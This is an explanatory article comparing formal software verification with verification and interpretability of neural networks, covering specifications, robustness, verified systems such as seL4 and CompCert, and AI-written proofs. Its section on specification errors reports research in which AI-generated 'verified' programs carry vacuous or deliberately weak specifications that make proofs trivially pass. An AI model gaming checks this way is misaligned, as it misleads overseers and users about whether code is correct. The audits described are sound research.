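# Interpretability and verification tools for machine learning, compared with software verification

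## What it means to verify a program and to verify a neural network

Software verification means showing that a program does what it should. It starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Its strictest form, formal verification, is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification for every input the specification covers. In machine learning, engineers choose the general shape of a program, and a computer then adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that result. Two research fields try to make up for this. Neural network verification applies the methods of formal verification to trained models, and interpretability is the study of how a trained model produces its outputs, in terms people can understand.

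Alan Turing did early work on both program proof and neural networks, as Albarghouthi (2021) recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. In 1948 Turing described "unorganized machines" that could learn, a very simple kind of neural network. In 1949 he proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number, by checking each instruction separately and then combining the results. The two fields then developed for decades with almost no contact.

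Two small examples show the difference: a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and an image classifier that must tell whether a camera picture contains a pedestrian.

### A sorting routine and its specification

Insertion sort builds an ordered list by putting one element at a time into its place. Below, `h : t` stands for a list with first element `h` and remainder `t`.

```
insert(x, [])    = [x]
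insert(x, h : t) = x : h : t          if x ≤ h
                 = h : insert(x, t)   otherwise

sort([])         = []
sort(h : t)      = insert(h, sort(t))
```

The teaching text *Insertion Sort* (2019), from Princeton University's computer science department, gives a full specification of sorting in two clauses. For every list, the output must be in ascending order, and it must be a permutation of the input (the same elements in some order). Both clauses are needed, because a routine that always returned the empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

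The proof needs two facts about `insert`: it adds `x` without losing or adding any other elements, and if it receives an ordered list, it returns an ordered list. If `sort` works on a list `t`, it also works on the longer list `h : t`, because it inserts `h` into an ordered permutation of `t`, and by the two facts the result is an ordered permutation of `h : t`. Since `sort` works on the empty list, it works on lists of length one, then length two, and so on, which means this short proof covers infinitely many inputs.

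*Insertion Sort* warns that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is the right one, a limit that applies to all formal verification. To help check the specification, it defines "in ascending order" twice, once by comparing each element with its neighbour and once by comparing every pair of positions in the list. Proving that the two definitions agree raises confidence that the specification is right but does not guarantee it. The program's correctness proof is easy with the neighbour definition and long and complicated with the other, although the two mean the same thing.

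### From testing to machine-checked proof

Most programmers never write such a proof. Instead, they test the program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the right ones. For example, a test might run `sort` on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and check that it returns 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. Tests take little effort and find many faults, but there are about 2 × 10^96 lists of ten 32-bit numbers, so any set of tests is a tiny sample. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) call testing necessary but not sufficient, and say the same of accuracy scores for machine-learning models.

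Static analysis examines the text of a program without running it. The analysers that count as formal methods replace the exact values of a variable with a coarser description that is easier to compute with, such as a lower and an upper bound. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a variable that takes values on either side of 4 but never 4 itself. An analyser that tracks only bounds has to include 4, and may raise a false alarm. Such a tool could show that an array version of insertion sort never reads past the end of the array, but it usually couldn't show that the output is in order.

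Model checking explores every state that a finite model of a system can reach. It has worked especially well on hardware, because a chip has finitely many states. Software often has far too many states to explore, or infinitely many, so someone has to build a simplified model, and the result holds only for that model. Bounded model checking follows executions up to a fixed length. On the sorting routine, it would find any bug that shows up on short lists but prove nothing about long ones.

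For a machine-checked proof, a person writes the argument or guides a program in finding it, and a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle checks each step. The Princeton text gives its sorting proof in Coq, and the C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code does. Urban and Miné write that the user's ingenuity, time and dedication limit what this method can establish.

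A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on any formal method. It is complete if, given enough time, it can settle every question of the kind it handles. Logic rules out a tool that is sound, complete and fully automatic for all programs, so designers give up some automation, generality or completeness. When a property fails, many tools return a counterexample, an input on which the system breaks the specification. Every proof also depends on a trusted base of things assumed to be correct, namely the specification, the model of the hardware and the proof checker. CompCert's guarantee, for instance, holds only for source programs with no undefined behaviour under the C standard.

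### Networks, weights and training

A neural network, in Albarghouthi's definition, is a graph whose nodes perform operations on real numbers, so that the whole graph is a function from one list of numbers to another. A very small one has an input x, a node that computes 2x + 1, and a node that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Together they compute

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

The factor 2 is a weight, the strength of a connection between nodes. The max operation is an activation function, in this case the popular ReLU. Such functions bend what would otherwise be a straight line, and networks built with them can approximate any continuous function. A node's activation is the number it passes on when the network runs. Practical networks arrange large numbers of nodes, also called neurons, in layers, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of activations from earlier layers.

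This definition allows proofs. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output also lies between 1 and 3. This theorem about a neural network covers infinitely many inputs, as the sorting theorem does.

Training sets the weights, which start at arbitrary values. The computer runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. In a classifier, the last layer holds one number z for each class, and a function called softmax gives class i the probability e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all classes k. The most probable class is the answer. A language model is a network whose "classes" are pieces of text. It computes a probability for each possible next piece from the text so far, and produces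 text by adding one piece at a time. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights.

### What counts as a picture of a pedestrian

Seen from outside, the pedestrian classifier is a function, like the sorting routine. It takes an array of pixels and returns yes or no. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a study of how machine learning fits the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, describes how that function could be specified in logic. A sufficient condition for being a pedestrian is having two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up. A necessary condition, such as a limit on height, rules objects out. Together they give only a partial specification, because they don't classify objects that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

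Even an object that meets the sufficient condition may not be a pedestrian. The study says only that it is one "with high likelihood", and a shop-window dummy would meet the condition. The condition also refers to legs and torsos, but the network's input is pixel values. Applying the condition would therefore require defining a leg in terms of pixels, which is the same kind of problem as defining a pedestrian that way.

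The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian, "a person going on foot", and notes that the specification might need to say "person" instead to match what the designers intend. A car must also stop for somebody in a wheelchair, who is not going on foot. The white paper concludes that the dataset has to count as part of the specification.

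Engineers use a large set of labelled pictures in place of the definition nobody can write. Such a set specifies the right answer only for the pictures in it. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures. Nearly all of them are noise, and no one has a formula that separates the street scenes from the noise. The dataset therefore has to be representative, which the white paper treats as a condition for the specification to be complete.

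Functional correctness means that a program faithfully implements some mathematical function. Albarghouthi concludes that this is an unrealistic goal for tasks like recognising images or translating English into Hindi, because people turn to deep learning for exactly those tasks that they cannot define mathematically. Part of the gap between the two fields therefore comes from the tasks rather than from neural networks, since a handwritten pedestrian detector would also lack a full specification.

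What researchers can write down are partial properties. The one they have studied most is local robustness: small changes to one given input do not change the network's answer. For a network f, a picture c and a small number ε, it reads:

for every picture x with |x_i − c_i| ≤ ε at every pixel i, class(f(x)) = class(f(c)).

This robustness specification is as exact as the one for the sorting routine, and a verifier can work with it, but it doesn't define which pictures contain a pedestrian. A classifier that answers "no" to every picture is perfectly robust, just as a routine that always returns the empty list always produces ordered output. The sorting specification rules out that routine by also requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, but nobody knows how to write the equivalent requirement for the classifier.

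The problem is milder when the inputs are named physical quantities. Albarghouthi gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that should advise a right turn if an intruder approaches from the left. The network's inputs include speeds and courses, so this property can be written as inequalities without dispute over what the words mean.

### Model, property, environment and data

Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, set the two kinds of verification side by side in a formula. Traditional formal methods aim to show

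M ⊨ P,

where M is the program or an abstract model of a system, P is the property, and the sign between them stands for "satisfies". M might be a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to take turns, and P the property that they never block one another for good. Where the surroundings matter, the task becomes E, M ⊨ P, with E a description of the environment, such as the operating system around a device driver. Other researchers use different letters for the same three ingredients: a system S in an environment E satisfies a property Φ. For machine learning, Wing proposed to make the assumptions about data explicit as well:

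D, M ⊨ P.

D covers both the data at hand for training and testing and the unseen data on which the model will have to work.

| Term | Sorting routine | Pedestrian classifier |
|---|---|---|
| M (or S), the object of the proof | A few lines of code | A graph and its weights, exact but unreadable |
| P (or Φ), the property | In order, and a permutation of the input | Only fragments, such as local robustness |
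| E, the environment | A caller that supplies a list | Streets, weather, people, the camera, the rest of the car |
| D, the data | No assumption: the proof covers every list | The pictures the car will meet |

M is easy to write down in both columns. The property becomes easier to state if M is the whole car, because "keep a minimum distance from everything on the road" doesn't require defining what a pedestrian looks like. Wing cites work by Seshia and colleagues for this view, which treats the network as a black box inside a larger system. E then becomes the difficult part, because a proof about the car needs a mathematical description of traffic. If that description lets other road users do anything at all, some collision is always possible and the property cannot be proved.

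D, the description of the data, has no counterpart in the sorting proof. A theorem about a program usually begins "for all inputs", and Wing asked what should replace that phrase for a learned model. Engineers build a classifier for the pictures that the world produces, so a theorem about it should cover more than the training pictures but not every conceivable distribution of pictures. Somebody has to specify the right class of distributions, and Wing acknowledged that this involves a circularity, since the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones that went into building the model. Traditional verification has a similar weakness, because it takes E and P on trust. Wing suggested either checking D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step.

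The right P also depends on the job. A system that spots cars on the road should give the same answer whether or not a car has a dent in its side, but a quality-control system in a car factory should not.

Wing named the "inherent probabilistic nature" of learned models as the other main difference from programs. However, a classifier with fixed weights computes the same numbers from the same picture every time. Probability enters through which pictures the classifier receives, and through properties such as fairness, which researchers often define in terms of averages.

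### Reading code and reading weights

In daily work, programmers rarely prove code correct and usually come to trust it in other ways. They read the source text, which in the sorting routine includes names like `insert` and `sort`, chosen to show other people what each part is for. Types, such as a declaration that `sort` takes a list of numbers and returns another, let a compiler reject some mistakes before the program runs. A debugger halts the program at a chosen line and displays the value of each variable. After a crash, a stack trace lists the chain of calls that led to it.

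A trained network comes with none of this, only its weights and the graph that connects them. Engineers who have the weights can halt the network at any layer and print every activation, but the activations have no names, and their type shows only that they are numbers. Wing compared a deep network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is perhaps a compiled program whose source is lost.

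A counterexample is also less helpful for repairing a neural network than for repairing a program. If `sort` returns a wrong list, the programmer can follow the computation to the faulty line, but if a classifier misses a pedestrian, every weight may have contributed a little. Wing left open whether the engineer should repair the model, amend the property or collect new data. Urban and Miné wished for methods that could trace a failed verification to a particular group of neurons.

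Interpretability research tries to explain how models work, but it lacked an agreed goal when Brundage, Avin and colleagues reviewed it in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They held that an explanation must give its user enough insight into how the model makes its predictions and must accurately reflect what the model does, a property called faithfulness. For example, if a model labels a picture "wolf" because of the snow in the background, a good explanation would show that. Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers have no independent record of how the model works to compare an explanation with, and they would not need the explanation if they had one. Brundage and colleagues warned that clear but misleading explanations could lead people to trust a system without good reason.

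### Who drew the comparison, and what they found missing

The same report, published in April 2020, contains one of the early systematic comparisons with software. In its appendix on formal verification, Brundage and colleagues noted that engineers had used such techniques on safety-critical systems for several decades, but judged the techniques for machine learning to be "still in their infancy". They gave three reasons. A model may behave differently in the field than it did under test, which makes it hard to formulate claims about it. Some components of machine-learning systems do not fit the mathematics of existing tools. Real models were usually too large for those tools. Brundage and colleagues called for AI-specific specifications, new techniques to check them, and joint work between the two research communities on networks that are easier to verify.

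The appendix by Brundage and colleagues also pointed to a gap in checking the ordinary code that surrounds every network. Researchers who ran a conventional static analyser on YOLO, a widely used vision program, had found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights. Tools for this work existed for C, but they found little beyond style checkers and type checkers for Python, the language of much machine learning.

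Wing's 2021 article put more weight on data and on composition. Engineers verify large programs by proving properties of the parts and combining the results, but nobody had worked out how a property proven for a neural network carries over to a larger system that contains it, such as a car. Each verification tool Wing surveyed dealt with a single property, and scaling the tools to industrial systems remained a challenge.

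Urban and Miné, also in 2021, compared machine learning with aviation. Aircraft software must be certified, which means that a regulator accepts a system as safe enough for a stated use. Since the 2010s, the governing standard has allowed formal methods as evidence, provided that they are sound. The tools they described can be combined so that one proves what another assumes. Frama-C proves that single functions meet their specifications, with 95% of the proof steps automatic in one industrial account. Its proofs assume that the program contains no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows, which the static analyser Astrée can establish for programs of up to a few million lines. The CompCert compiler then ensures that both results also hold for the compiled code that runs on the aircraft.

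Nearly all the machine learning verification methods that Urban and Miné reviewed started from a finished network, and few covered training or data preparation. Urban and Miné considered data preparation the most fragile stage, because programmers treat its code as throwaway and a mistake in it can still yield a plausible result. Many proofs also assumed exact real arithmetic, although computers round. Urban and Miné wanted guarantees beyond the neighbourhood of single inputs, including guarantees for unexpected inputs such as those from a broken sensor.

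Verification tools have improved since these three accounts were written, so their lists of gaps are dated. Their complaint about specifications has held up better. In December 2025, Dolcetti and colleagues still found that most research dealt with simple networks. The models in the field's annual competition had between a few hundred and a few million weights. Dolcetti and colleagues added that specifications are even harder to write for models that generate text or images, because there is no label to hold constant. Local robustness then has to mean that similar inputs yield similar content, which requires a definition of similarity for outputs such as a paragraph of prose.

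## The record of formally verified software

Since the 2000s, engineers have proved a small number of real programs correct and put them into use. Their projects give a fair idea of how much work such proofs take. Other researchers have since attacked several of the programs, which provides evidence of how far one can rely on a proof.

### A kernel, a compiler, an airliner and a cloud service

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney finished the proof in 2009, after 20 person-years of work. It runs to 200,000 lines, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the ratio as 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

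Klein's team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification set out what each request to the kernel should do, an executable model added the data structures and algorithms, and the C code added the details of the machine. In the proof assistant Isabelle, the team proved that the C code does only what the model allows and that the model does only what the specification allows, so the C code also does only what the specification allows. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and programming the kernel had taken a little over two person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began in earnest, and the proof found another 144.

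CompCert, the verified C compiler, translates a program in a series of passes, each into a slightly lower-level language. Xavier Leroy and colleagues defined each language mathematically, proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, and combined the proofs into one covering all the passes. This took about six person-years. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the team behind Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, puts CompCert's proofs at eight times the length of the compiler and says people verify so little software because it takes this much work.

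The static analyser Astrée needs far less labour per line because it proves much less. In 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, and in 80 minutes on an ordinary PC proved it free of run-time errors such as division by zero and out-of-bounds memory access. Patrick Cousot's group in Paris, which built Astrée, had to tailor it to this kind of program. A general-purpose analyser cannot accurately track values through the digital filters that smooth sensor readings, and raises false alarms wherever one occurs, so the group added a way of representing numbers that suits filters. The proof did not cover whether the software flies the aircraft properly, which Airbus had to establish by other means.

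Amazon's cloud division has mostly verified designs rather than code. Since 2011 its engineers have described their distributed systems in TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport, and run a model checker on the descriptions. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in 2015 that engineers could learn the language in two to three weeks. In DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, the model checker found a fault that took 35 steps to appear and that design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed. No proof connects such a model to the production code, so a programmer can still implement a correct design wrongly. Amazon later narrowed this gap with tests for Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties of the model. They compare the model with the production code on millions of random inputs.

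Only a tiny share of the world's software has a proof, whatever counts as one. The Linux kernel has around 40 million lines of code, more than 4,000 times as many as seL4. Even the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed for memory safety, is a lot to verify. Engineers from Amazon, academics and volunteers are working on it in a public contest, but the organisers write in the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* that they do not expect a fully verified library soon.

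Besides cost, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites missing tools and slow adoption as part of the explanation. Old languages such as COBOL, which is still common, may lack a precise mathematical definition of what their statements mean, and proving theorems about a program requires one. Even when someone produces a verified replacement for a program, its users may keep the old one.

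### Where the faults turned up

Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct output. If a program prints different results when compiled by two different compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

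CompCert had bugs too, but all were in parts that the proof didn't cover. Some were in the front end, which prepares the source text for the verified passes and had no proof at the time. Others came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert sometimes generated an instruction with a number too large for the 16 bits available, which the proof didn't rule out because the model set no limit on the number. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified passes in tests that used about six years of processor time, although many of the other compilers' bugs were in the corresponding passes. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

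Pedro Fonseca and colleagues got a similar result in 2017 with three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In such systems, several computers keep a shared record even when some of them fail or messages go missing, and the protocols for doing this are easy to get wrong. The team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to its surroundings, for example by writing to disk or sending messages over the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The team found no mistakes in the protocols, which the proofs covered.

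In both studies the faults lay in the trusted base. These faults matter to anyone who buys a verified system, because a server can still lose data through unverified disk code. But the proofs made bugs rare in the verified part, so people knew where to look for the remaining ones. Fonseca's team built a test kit for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

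seL4 has faced deliberate attackers. In a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put it on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave a team of professional hackers full control of one of the virtual machines on board. The hackers could not break out of it or disturb the flight. This is good evidence for the isolation that seL4's proof promises, although one exercise with one team can't show that no way out exists.

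The trusted base of a modern proof can have many parts. One project proved in Lean that parts of a system called SP1 correctly imitate a processor that follows RISC-V, an open processor design. According to a list published by the Ethereum Foundation, anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the official mathematical model of RISC-V, the tool that translates this model into Lean, the tool that translates SP1's Rust code into Lean, every later processing step, and the theorem statements together with any axioms they use. If a translation tool made a mistake, for instance, the proof would be valid but would apply to the wrong code or the wrong processor model.

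Commercial users have begun to argue over the boundary between verified and unverified code. In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company that advertises formal verification, and later added more. Cryspen answered with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification. The firms are in open conflict, and Symbolic Software's account gives only one side. Still, customers could not easily tell from the word "verified" which lines of the libraries had a proof.

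Verification tools can also be wrong. Two of Fonseca's 16 bugs were in such tools, and researchers have found faults in verifiers for neural networks too. In December 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, reported a search for such errors in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers asked Claude to prove Rust's central promise, that a program which avoids the keyword `unsafe` never touches invalid memory. Claude found dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the system has freed it, through a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Claude also found over 100 flaws in the part of Linux that checks small add-on programs before the kernel runs them. The compiler and the Linux checker are both in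 the trusted base of much software whose developers have never attempted a proof.

### The objection of 1979

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), written long before any of these systems existed, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never deserve the trust given to mathematical proofs. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem as others read the proof, explain it to colleagues, look for a simpler version, try to refute it and use the result in their own work, finding errors along the way. They argued that program proofs would never go through this process because they are too long and dull for anyone to read for pleasure or build a theory on, so a bare verdict of "verified" from a computer should persuade no one. They added that the specification of a real program would be about as long and intricate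 as the program, and that programs change too often for proofs to keep up.

The paper made many computer scientists angry. Edsger Dijkstra, one of the founders of the field, called it "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply came with proof assistants, in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Nobody has to read the 200,000 lines of proof about seL4, because Isabelle's kernel has checked them, and mathematicians and engineers have tested that kernel on many other proofs. The Csmith result supports this reply, since Csmith found far fewer bugs in CompCert's verified passes than in the passes of compilers that thousands of programmers had used and inspected.

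The reply does not extend to specifications, because a kernel cannot check whether a theorem is the one somebody wanted. Keles (2026) makes the same distinction in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, arguing that proofs need no outside review but definitions, models and provers do. Because a proof makes a claim about all inputs, a mistake in any of these can invalidate the whole claim, whereas a bug report is easy for a person to check. Keles also thinks that CompCert and seL4 went through a social process. Reviewers examined them in depth, other researchers built verified systems on top of them, and the researchers who built them would have lost their reputations by proving something trivial. On this account, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong about the proofs but right that trust in a verified program depends on people, in this case a small community that could read everything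 its members produced. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, which is more than such a community can read.

### Proofs written by AI

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why writing proofs suits language models, which often produce confident nonsense. In most uses somebody has to catch the nonsense, but a proof checker rejects every invalid step and the model tries again, so errors only waste time. Kleppmann also expects AI to raise demand for formal verification, because a machine-written proof would be better than having people review all the code that machines write. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, likewise names AI programming as the main reason for engineers' new interest in formal verification, since agents leave people with a poorer understanding of their own programs.

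In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published the largest result so far in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude proved that code from 123 existing open-source libraries does not crash. Their developers had not written them with verification in mind, whereas the seL4 and CompCert teams had designed their programs and proofs together.

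The method starts from fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program huge numbers of random or mutated inputs and watching for crashes. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a service in which Google fuzzes open-source software around the clock. For each library, developers have written short test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) counts 239 of these entry points in the project. A fuzzer runs such a test on as many inputs as time allows. Anthropic and Theorem kept the test and changed the claim, roughly to this:

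for every input x shorter than 64 MB, running the compiled test program on x ends in a normal exit.

A normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (a condition that a programmer has written into the code as a requirement). The existing tests thus supplied a specification, and Claude did not have to work out what an XML parser or an image decoder is for. This is a large part of why the project could cover so many libraries.

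The proof was about machine code. A compiler turned each test program into RISC-V instructions, and Claude reasoned about these in Rocq, using a mathematical model of the processor and of the parts of Linux that a running program relies on. Keles gives two reasons for working at this level. The compiler no longer has to be trusted, and one model can cover many programming languages because their code compiles to the same instruction set.

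Sometimes the theorem was false because the program had a bug that could make it crash. Claude then wrote a patch, and the proof could start again on the corrected code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser. The theorem then applies to the patched program and gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old version.

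The proofs are far too long for people to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both put the total at about 180 million lines, although Keles writes of a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. 239 proofs of that length would total about 143 million lines, which fits the lower figure. For comparison, the whole seL4 proof has 200,000 lines.

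Each theorem is narrow, covering only one test entry point and the library functions it calls. Most servers and personal computers have processors other than RISC-V and run a version of the library compiled separately, so their users must again trust the compiler. Keles considers the remaining trusted base "huge" because it includes the models of the processor and of Linux. Above all, not crashing is a weak property. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, as would a library full of logic bugs, which break a program's intended rules without making it fail visibly. Anthropic's December study compared four ways of finding logic bugs with a language model. According to Faisal, having the model read the code and having it attempt an informal proof worked best, but neither yields a guarantee.

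Stronger theorems are possible where a written standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a data compression method, correct against RFC 1950, which defines the format. This proof is closer to the seL4 team's because it concerns whether the output is right.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents, with a proof about the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. News reports at the time put the figure at six million lines or more. The job took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), and DeepMind estimates that comparable work used to take expert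 teams years. People decided what to prove, the agents proved it, and only about one per cent of the code base needed human review.

A security theorem can be true and still leave out the attack that matters, so the team tested the system on known bugs. Schock says they took two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This tested the specification as much as the agents, because the altered code could have passed under a weaker definition of security. But two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both beforehand. The proof also covers less than its title suggests. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the verified program was a small harness for setting up sessions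 and exchanging messages between two people, and the rest of Signal's library, libsignal, was not covered.

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes a project to formalize a program that has no specification. Python has a reference manual, but in practice CPython, the standard program for running Python code, defines the language. Andrews and Zhang had an AI model copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. The agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a function was accepted only after a second agent had checked the work. By November 2026 the project had 4,071 accepted functions, 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas, and covered 16% of CPython. It had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs are about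 the Lean copies, and only the tests connect these to the C code, as with Amazon's Cedar.

Teams of the same size could not have completed any of these projects in 2024. The projects show that writing proofs, which limited verification for decades, now takes much less work. As a result, more software has some kind of machine-checked guarantee, though most of the new guarantees are weaker than seL4's.

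### Errors in the specification

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with specifications and models, but independent audits suggest the same.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examines CLEVER, a collection of 161 small programming problems for testing whether AI can write verified code in Lean. Each problem comes with an English description and a reference specification written by a human expert. The AI system first writes its own specification from the description, without seeing the reference, and proves that the two are logically equivalent. Then it writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. When CLEVER was published in 2025, the best systems completed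 all of these steps on one of the 161 problems.

Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on all 161 problems in CLEVER and told them to report any that seemed impossible, with arguments or counterexamples. The agents flagged so many that the audit became the main result. In 80 problems, the reference specification was arguably wrong because it contradicted the English description or the test cases. Many of the reference specifications were too permissive. Another 13 problems had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a different reading from the expert's. Sosso and colleagues sent every finding to CLEVER's developers, who accepted them all and are correcting the collection. This agreement makes it less likely that the agents were wrongly reporting problems they had simply failed to solve.

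The agents did well, and the better ones proved up to 92.3% of their programs correct on the problems with a sound reference. In its first run, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 147 specifications that it judged to be admissible readings of the English, but it could prove only 59 of them equivalent to the reference. Most of the other proofs failed because the two specifications meant different things. The agents judged admissibility themselves, with inspection by Sosso and colleagues, so those judgements are less certain than a machine-checked proof. But if experts got about half of their specifications wrong for problems this small, one shouldn't expect a specification of a large program to be right because an expert wrote it.

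Testing a specification by checking its equivalence with a reference can also fail when both contain a contradiction. No program could satisfy either one, so the two are logically equivalent and the checker accepts the match.

A second audit looked at missing specifications. In Dafny, a programmer states what a method must achieve in an `ensures` clause, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without this clause, the verifier still checks that the program terminates and makes no illegal memory access, and reports success if those checks pass. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier research group's system for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and counted the specifications in the programs that passed.

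| Benchmark | Programs generated | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any `ensures` clause | Accepted programs whose clause refers to the separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

Around nine in ten "verified" programs therefore carried no clause stating what they were supposed to compute. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the earlier group, whose example prompt contained no such clause and relied on tests at run time. The last column is a rough measure because it excludes meaningful clauses that a programmer has written directly into the method and counts empty ones with the right name. The column before it is stronger evidence, because a method without any `ensures` clause has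 no functional claim to prove.

A clause can also be present, correctly connected and far too weak. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate this with a method that should return the largest number in a list. In Dafny, such a case could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

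The verifier accepts this program. The program returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and this counts as correct because 0 is not negative. An adequate predicate would require that `r` occurs in the list and that no element exceeds `r`. The mistake is easy to see here because the specification is one line long.

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often verified programs fail tests, using their own system, which rejects any program whose clause doesn't refer to the specification. The system generated Rust programs for two sets of problems. Among the fully verified programs, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) in one set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) in the other failed tests the system had not been given. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause these failures, and the totals don't separate the causes.

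Even a program that passed the tests could have a poor specification. Vempaty and colleagues took 1,316 programs from the second set that the verifier had accepted and that had passed the tests, and applied a stricter check. Part of this check turns the specification into a small program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs, or 40.7%, passed the whole check. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes the same risk for systems that generate C code and its specification together, since an AI that writes both can make the proof easy by writing a specification that requires too little.

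## What logic and complexity theory say about the difference

Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler, but no large vision network has a proof of comparable scope. Theory alone would suggest that neural networks are easier to verify than programs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it does what it should, but an algorithm can decide all the standard questions about ReLU networks, whose only activation function is ReLU.

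### Rice's theorem

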